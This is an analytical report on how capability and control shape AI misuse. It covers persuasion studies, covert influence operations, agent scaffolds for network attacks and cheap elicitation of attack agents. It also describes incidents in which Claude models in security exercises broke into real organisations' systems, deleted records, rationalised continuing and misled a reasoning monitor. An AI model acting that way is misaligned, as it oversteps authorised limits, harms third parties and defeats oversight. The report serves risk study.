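Removing safeguards was cheap in both 2023 and 2026, so control can't explain the difference between Llama 2, which misled its users with invented citations, and GLM-5.3, which finds new flaws in browsers. Because refusals offer little protection in open models, capability increasingly determines their potential for misuse.

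The estimated marginal risk of an open model also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with existing tools, and five open models are released in turn, each adding 4 percentage points. Comparing each model with the one before will show a small marginal risk five times, although the attacker's chance has tripled to 30%. Comparing an open model with a closed one can also mislead. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and if the closed model has weak safeguards, the open one looks harmless mainly by comparison.

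*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal-risk approach but argues that comparing a model with existing tools on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow. People can fine-tune the model afterwards, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the safeguards remain easy to bypass. The paper therefore proposes explicit triggers for new evaluations. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues called for this.

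Defences can improve after a model is released, which would lower its marginal risk. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures can make it harder for the pictures to reach an audience, though they don't make an image model harder to steer.

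## 2023–2026: Propaganda and persuasion

The developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 worried that people would use the models for propaganda, but propagandists then still needed someone to select and edit the output. In this field, good control means that a model argues the side its user chose, suits the intended audience, keeps a consistent persona, and does this well enough that nobody has to check each text before it goes out. By 2025 researchers could let models argue live with tens of thousands of people without an editor.

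### Experiments on what makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and rated the statement again. On average, their final ratings were 9.4 points further toward the model's assigned side than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

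GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 41% more persuasive in conversation with participants than in a 200-word message it wrote for them to read. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers varied four things separately.

- **Size.** They took open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same chat training, so that differences in persuasiveness would come from the original models.
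- **Prompting.** They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The most basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as it could.
- **Post-training.** This is any training after a model has learned to predict text, so it includes instruction tuning. The researchers fine-tuned some models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.
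- **Personalisation.** Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the original training, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, only models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 |
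| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from larger models or personalisation. When a reward model chose its replies, the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

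The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all models, 81% of checkable claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was 62% with the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% with other prompts. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and the model made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate.

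Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasion apparently depended on the number of claims, since each additional one was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and models that make more claims get more of them wrong. An honest campaign would count these errors as a failure of control, but a propagandist may not care about them unless they expose the operation.

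### Capability and control in these results

Model size is a reasonable proxy for capability here, though larger models also tend to be easier to steer. Prompting and choosing among replies mostly add control, as picking the best drafts by hand did with GPT-2, but here a reward model does the choosing, so it takes no human time. On this reading, the small model already had much of the larger one's persuasive ability, and better steering brought it out.

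However, the comparison between computation and steering depends heavily on how much of each the researchers compared. A tenfold increase in computation adds less than a good prompt does, but the models with identical chat training differed about 5,000-fold in computation, or 3.7 factors of ten. At 1.83 points per factor of ten, that difference adds nearly 7 points, more than any prompt or post-training method added. The results therefore support the claim that the next gains will come more from prompting and post-training than from computation, but they don't show that capability mattered less in making models persuasive in the first place.

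The claim about post-training is also weaker for the best commercial models, because the reward model gave them only 0.63 points. The larger gain of 3.50 points comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published what it changed between them. The new training may have taught the model something, made it easier to steer, or both.

Every model in the study had some form of chat training, so the study can't show how persuasive a model is when control is as poor as it was with GPT-3, and it can't test the old claim that poor control kept propagandists away. It also had no human persuaders for comparison, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI does better than experts in written conversation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found sizable effects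 on political behaviour as well as stated opinions, with behaviour measured partly by whether people signed real petitions.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments discussed politics with a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, since nobody knows how many people would choose to have such long, demanding discussions on their own.

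Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on their own chatbot platform. Their scenario was a company that secretly tells its chatbot to influence users. Such a company has far more control over the model than any customer, and it already has an audience. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

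Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the payment had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by an estimated 21 points.

A lack of persuasive ability can't explain this, because in a separate survey the same two models moved opinion on the payment in one conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared an earlier Claude Sonnet with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Velez and colleagues cite it as showing that the Claude Sonnet family tends to be more persuasive.

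Many users never raised a suitable topic. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never had a conversation that mentioned the payment.

Rare exposure explains some of the weak result, but not most of it. Among people whom the hidden argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.068, about twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The chatbot had to keep the argument brief to hide it, using a median of 54 words naming the payment per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Time also mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people had last seen the hidden argument weeks before they were measured.

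A preliminary test on the same platform suggests that a hidden slant works better once people are discussing the subject it concerns. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations. The issue and the comparison group differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

A company could try harder to persuade users, but they noticed even this restrained attempt. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could also train it to persuade.

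### How influence operations used the models

In the roughly two and a half years to October 2026, OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations that had used its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The GPT-3 paper had correctly predicted that more steerable models would attract such groups. But the models had also become more capable and much easier to access, so this doesn't show that a lack of control had kept them away.

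From the start, operators used AI alongside older methods. When OpenAI reported on several operations in May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo said all of them mixed AI-generated and human content (Michigan Public, 2024). AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better.

Operators can now specify what they want in some detail. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans of various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other asked for short, colloquial comments in bulk and for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but most of the other requests were ordinary writing tasks that it had little reason to refuse.

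Operators still had imperfect control over a model's style. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operator who sometimes asked for text without long dashes, so that readers would not recognise it as AI writing. A Ghanaian news website published one of the operator's articles after someone had removed the dashes, which garbled the text.

In some of the most elaborate operations, AI wrote very little of the published material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts whose promoters used ChatGPT for social media posts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, so the operation had little need for a model to write them.

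OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two more cases. In the first, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also had it produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In the second case, Iranians used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names.

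OpenAI rates the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6.

| Operation | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese comments on data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Iranian social media comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | 3, low end |
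| Russian articles on African politics under an invented academic's name | Few social media followers, but articles on mainstream news sites | 4, low end |
| Iranian articles | Almost 100 published or republished, one outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The research centre was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted, and AI supplied relatively little of its content.

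### Distribution as the limit

Nimmo argued in 2024 that AI does not solve an operation's main problem, which is getting its content in front of people in a credible way. The best evidence is a Russian content farm described in OpenAI's February 2026 report. An operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827.

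All six tweets came from the same model and the same request, so neither capability nor control probably explains a gap of more than 2,600-fold. This wasn't a proper experiment, and the operator might have given the best tweet to the largest account, but one short text is unlikely to have been thousands of times better than another. The Iranian case supports the same conclusion. The operation used one company's models to write both articles and comments, but only the articles, which appeared in other people's publications, drew much of an audience. Across all 30 operations, OpenAI finds that those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts.

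However, distribution depends partly on the quality of the text, because an editor has to accept an article before the outlet's readers can see it. Bot Mutiny reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A believable persona can also gather followers over time. The chance of managing the steps outside the model, set at 0.1 in the earlier arithmetic, therefore rises somewhat as the model improves.

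This effect is easy to overstate, because operations placed false stories long before language models existed. OpenAI said the two operations of October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" but with some easier workflows. For public posts and articles, distribution therefore seems to limit operators much more than control does. The models can already write what the operators ask for, and better steering would do little to widen the reach of an account with 827 followers.

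### Which operations come to light

All of this evidence comes from operations that somebody caught. OpenAI can see what people type into its own products, but it can't see what an operator does with an open model run privately.

A case from February 2026 shows how much of an influence campaign can stay hidden from an AI provider. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI learned of this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

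Low measured reach could therefore reflect which operations get caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 operations reach 1,000 people each and 10 reach a million each, for an average of about 101,000. If investigators catch 40% of the small operations but only 10% of the large ones, because the large ones are more skilled, the average among those caught is about 28,000. If the rates are reversed, because large audiences attract attention, the average is about 308,000. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

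The evidence from the tweets is less doubtful because it comes from comparing accounts within one operation. An operation's own records don't reliably show its reach, since the Russian operation in Latin America took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

Studies of elections provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies' reports. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a classified American assessment found influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China but no evidence that any had successfully interfered. After the November 2026 midterm elections, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the* (CNA, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI advertisements and foreign campaigns. Experts told CNA that the real harm may lie in deeper divisions and lost trust, which vote counts don't measure.

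The quiet midterms are weaker evidence because the United States was looking less hard for foreign interference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* states that the Trump administration had scaled back work against foreign disinformation. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) cites sources who said that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened before the vote.

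Public posts are also the easiest kind of propaganda to find. The experiments found private conversation more persuasive, and an operation that used an open model to talk with people one at a time would leave few public traces. But it would still need people willing to talk about politics. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A fake social media account could start such conversations, which a discreet chatbot can't easily do, but it would have to get strangers to reply.

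## 2023–2026: Agent scaffolding and cyberattacks

People who ran influence campaigns mostly asked a chatbot for text and did everything else themselves. Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, each depending on the result of the last, so a model that only writes text can't do it alone. A scaffold lets the model act, and one of the first popular scaffolds was AutoGPT, which in April 2023 was the top trending project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It had GPT-4 divide a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order, save them and carry them out.

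Most scaffolds work in roughly the same way.

1. The user sets a goal, and the software tells the model which tools it can use, such as a web browser or a command line.
2. The model writes the action it wants to take, and the software carries it out.
3. The software adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses its next action.
4. As the record grows, the software shortens it or moves parts of it to a separate memory that the model can search.
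5. A test, or another copy of the model, checks the work and sends back anything that failed.

The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. Early versions were not very good. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of four agents. They could generally do tasks like finding a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

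### Reliability over many steps

Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right to finish a job, and it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the job is p²⁰, which is about 12% if p is 90% and about 82% if p is 99%. A chatbot that answers nine out of ten questions correctly is quite useful, but an agent with the same error rate usually fails at long jobs.

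Retries greatly change this, but only if the failure is detected. The table shows four versions of the 20-step job, all with 90% reliability on each try.

| Arrangement | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| No retries | 12% |
| One retry of the whole job | 23% |
| One retry of each failed step, with half of the failures noticed | 32% |
| One retry of each failed step, with every failure noticed | 82% |

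In the last row, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so a single retry has the same effect as raising each step's reliability from 90% to 99%. The whole job then takes about 22 tries. Repeating the whole job until it works would take about 13 runs, or up to 260 steps, to reach the same chance of success, so a good check on each step is much more efficient than rerunning the job.

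These figures assume that a second try has the same chance as the first, which is often wrong. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measured this for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, the agent succeeds half the time overall. Ten independent tries at 50% would almost guarantee success, but here ten tries would bring the overall rate only to about 67%, because the agent never solves a third of the tasks. (METR made six runs per task, so "always failed" means failed six times, and a hundred tries might find a few more solutions.)

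A step can fail because the model lacks the skill to do it, which is a capability problem that retrying won't help much. It can also fail because the model has the skill but loses track of the goal, repeats a useless command or misreads a result. This is a control problem, and a better scaffold can often fix it. Suppose the best available scaffold completes the 20-step job 82% of the time, and a user with a plain loop completes it 12% of the time. In P = C × S, capability (C) is then 0.82 and this user's control (S) is about 0.15. The split is imperfect because a scaffold can also contain skills that the model lacks.

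### The gain from scaffolds, measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements that raise scores on very different tests. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C gets a better score after some enhancement, and reaching that score without the enhancement would have taken an amount C′, then the gain is

C′ / C

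"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (2023) used published results to estimate the gains from prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning. Most of these enhancements improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

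| Enhancement | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic, dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent that explores and compares several courses of action | Short programming problems | Over 10 | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | Over 26 | About 200 times higher |
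| InstructGPT's training | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training | Many standard language tests | None | Unchanged |

The figure for LATS comes from a test in which GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5. The agent called the model about 80 times per problem, but each call costs little, so someone with a few valuable targets can easily afford this. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $50 million worth of computation.

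InstructGPT's two rows closely fit the distinction between capability and control. The same training improved results on a test of following instructions as much as thousands of times more computation would, but did not improve results on many tests of knowledge and language. Such a large gain probably means that adding computation is a very inefficient way to improve control, rather than that the model became thousands of times better.

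Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if larger models hardly do better on a test, any enhancement looks enormous. For one combination of methods on a mathematics test, their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000, and they called some of their estimates implausibly high. They did no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. The gain may also differ for larger models. For agents that browse the web or run code, the measure can be meaningless, since no amount of training lets a model without tools do those things. We also can't simply multiply the gains from several enhancements, because they probably overlap. The numbers are good evidence that cheap additions can matter as much as a much larger training run, but any single one could be far off.

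### Two controlled experiments on cyberattacks

Companies hire specialists called red teams to attack their networks and find the weaknesses before criminals do. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this work by itself. They built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts at each. In one setup, the model wrote low-level commands directly, using a prompt the researchers had prepared with an expert. In the other, the model chose from a few broad tasks, and Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network, used ordinary programs to carry them out and keep track of what the model had found.

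An attempt counted as successful if it reached at least one of the network's critical computers or files. The model succeeded at least once in 37 of the 40 networks with the layer, compared with 3 without it. With the layer, it succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks, but reached every critical computer and file in only 9. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model use.

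In Singer and colleagues' experiment on ten of the networks, the software around the model mattered much more than the model's size. Small models with the layer succeeded in nine networks, while larger models without it succeeded in two.

Part of the evidence supports attributing the whole jump from 3 to 37 to control. Without the layer, 47% to 90% of the model's actions were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. Singer and colleagues also removed the broad tasks but left the model with 19 ready-made smaller actions that mirrored the ones the layer used. Although the necessary actions were available, none of ten different models could combine them to succeed in any of the ten networks.

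Broad tasks help partly because the model has fewer decisions to get right. A job with 100 small steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds about 37% of the time. If reliable programs bundle those into 20 larger steps, each still 99% reliable, the job succeeds about 82% of the time.

However, the programs also had skills that the models lacked. Without the layer, the models made errors in between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks they attempted. When Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 do the work of all the programs as well as the planning, it failed in all three networks they tried. When it replaced only one program, it could still succeed in all three, depending on which program it replaced. An older attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model also made almost no progress. So neither the planning nor the ready-made skill was enough alone, and the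 experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The test networks also had no defenders, and all their weaknesses were publicly known. A real company might have noticed the attack and cut it off, which is a limit outside the model. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's newer models because a safeguard in the company's API against unauthorised control also stopped the researchers from using the models to carry out attacks.

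Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with very little money and no outside help. They tested an open model with 32 billion parameters on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player solves a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. On 36 challenges from a competition for high school students, the agent's average success rate was 58%. They raised that rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, using eight hours on one advanced processor, which cost less than $36.

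The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than simply trying again. Further training on only 33 of the agent's own successful attempts also helped. Too much of this training, however, made the agent's answers more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

Wei and colleagues gave the model no new information, so these gains came from elicitation. A safety test that stopped at 58% would have underestimated what an attacker on a small budget could do. Cybersecurity suits these methods because attackers can usually tell whether they got in, which matches the case in the earlier table where every failure is noticed.

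But retries help only when the attacker can start again. An attacker can try a thousand times on a copy of a program on their own computer, but a live system may lock the account after a few failed logins. Wei and colleagues found that most of the gains that took little computation depended on being able to reset. An attacker with one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computation. The study also used a fairly weak model and fairly easy challenges, even for 2025, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models and harder challenges.

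*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents' success on capture-the-flag challenges still rose steadily with spending. On tasks where the agent had to investigate an attack from a company's records, the strongest models came close to their best result within about 20 tool calls. More spending therefore helped attackers more than defenders, at least on these two sets of tests.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

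If a new model can plan, remember its goal and notice its own mistakes, a scaffold that does these things for it should help less. The evidence for this is mixed.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best agents with the best models in a minimal scaffold on a software engineering test. The difference was greatest in late 2024, when better scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap showed signs of closing by October 2025, but AISI could not tell why. Scaffold builders may need time to catch up with each new model, and any two scores converge as both approach 100%.

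METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents, which the companies had put a lot of work into, with METR's much more general scaffolds. METR recalculated the results many times with randomly redrawn data to see whether any difference was due to chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of these recalculations, effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

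*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues almost the opposite, that much of the recent gain in practical usefulness came from Claude Code and Codex and that METR's main chart misses it. METR's comparison partly answers this. But METR also noted that these products are mostly for people who check in on the agent as it works, while its tests involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. A product can therefore give its users much more control without improving results in METR's test. For misuse, this means the test is more informative about unattended attacks than about attacks by a skilled person working with an agent.

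The clearest evidence against shrinking gains from scaffolding comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require research with tools. The results did not consistently support Starace's advance prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, by 28 percentage points, more than for the two smaller Claude models. For GPT-5.5, it changed accuracy by only 6 points.

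I would not lean heavily on the 28 points.

The figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures lowers it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two. Starace left the models' reasoning mode off, so a scaffold with a planning stage may have supplied planning that the models normally do themselves.

For the best models on unattended software work, a simple loop now seems to work about as well as an elaborate one, but on other tasks the scaffold can still matter a lot. Where scaffolds matter less, control is no less important, because developers have trained the model to do some of what the scaffold used to do. This probably helps attackers, because an attacker whose model works well in a simple loop doesn't have to write a scaffold like Incalmo, which took about 8,000 lines of code.

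### How long a task models can finish

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, combines capability and control in one number. METR records how long skilled people take to do a task, then has an agent try the same task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate for the agent. The agent itself usually runs for much less time.

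In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, a one-hour horizon would mean 50% reliability per hour, and a 27-hour horizon about 97.5%. Real tasks are less regular than this, so these percentages only roughly indicate how much more reliable agents have become.

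The exact lengths of the time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

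Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about many other kinds of misuse, because much of an attack consists of steps that clearly succeed or fail. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the length of task that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Such progress is one reason companies have restricted access to some of their most capable models.

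### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how the group used Claude Code to attack companies and government agencies. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports that there were roughly 30 attacks and that AI carried out up to 80% to 90% of the work.

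Some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks, which discussed their doubts but argued that the case raised a real problem regardless of the commercial narrative around it. The doubts are reasonable, since Anthropic sells the model whose abilities it was describing. But Anthropic also disclosed that its own safeguards had failed, which a company would have no obvious reason to invent.

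The figure of 80% to 90% is also easy to misread because it measures how much of the work the model did, not how difficult that work was. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and the model is 99% reliable on 18 of them but only 50% reliable on the two that take judgement. Working alone, the model succeeds about 21% of the time. If a person takes over those two steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, the success rate rises to about 75%. The model still does 90% of the steps, but the attack would usually fail without the person.

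Even if we accept the account completely, it doesn't show uplift, because a state-sponsored group already has skilled people and nobody outside it knows how many of the attacks would have succeeded without Claude. The campaign supports the more limited claim that by late 2025 competent attackers could steer a model through long stretches of an intrusion and thought it worth doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including further cyber operations.

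### Aiming a model and keeping it within limits

In 2026, models broke into real systems although no one had asked them to. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

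All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic published an assessment of the models' actions in September 2026.

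| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real or off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package to a public library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | In reruns, stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real; attacked much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised it |
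| An internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated third parties | Stopped when it realised they were real, but carried on in most reruns |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models sometimes tried to stop the task, but none pursued anything other than the exercise they had been given. The testers had excellent control over the goal, which they set once and the model pursued without further steering, but very poor control over what the model did along the way. A model can reliably pursue the goal it is given and still fail to stay within limits.

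Anthropic at first said the models attacked real systems because they believed everything was a simulation. It later concluded that this explanation was too generous, because the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one test, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The recreations were simulations, so the rates on the real internet could differ. The configuration error was not necessary for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by AISI in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and also took unauthorised actions.

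An attacker may need an agent only to pursue its assigned goal, not to stay within limits. A criminal who wants money may not care if the agent also breaks into a few companies that weren't on the list. A company that hires a red team needs the team to stay out of other people's systems and not delete anything, so a model that ignores limits is nearly useless for that work. Tests that combine both kinds of control into one score could therefore make a model look too unreliable for anyone to use, even if it is reliable enough for an attacker.

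Some attackers need to limit what an agent does. A spy wants to remain unnoticed, and an agent that uploads malware to a public software library is likely to attract attention. Opus 4.7's mistake was also partly one of targeting, because it attacked the wrong company. But an extortionist who runs an agent against hundreds of targets can tolerate many such errors, just as a spammer with disposable accounts could tolerate GPT-3's incoherent messages.

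Software outside the model can also limit what it does. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour and that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Someone who runs an open model in their own scaffold can leave out all of these safeguards and still direct the model at a target.

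## 2024–2026: Uplift studies of knowledge and planning

Uplift studies try to measure whether a beginner can use a model to do things they otherwise couldn't. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, but as METR (2026) points out, that result left this question open. To find out whether models help with plans for biological attacks, researchers ask people to write such plans and have experts grade them, because nobody can try out a plan and see straight away whether it works, as an attacker usually can with a computer network.

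### How an uplift study works

Researchers usually divide people at random into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use a model. If the groups are large enough, the difference between their average scores is a fair estimate of the uplift.

The meaning of the difference depends on who takes part. Beginners have the most to learn from a model but are the worst at noticing its mistakes, while people with PhDs can check its answers but may not need them.

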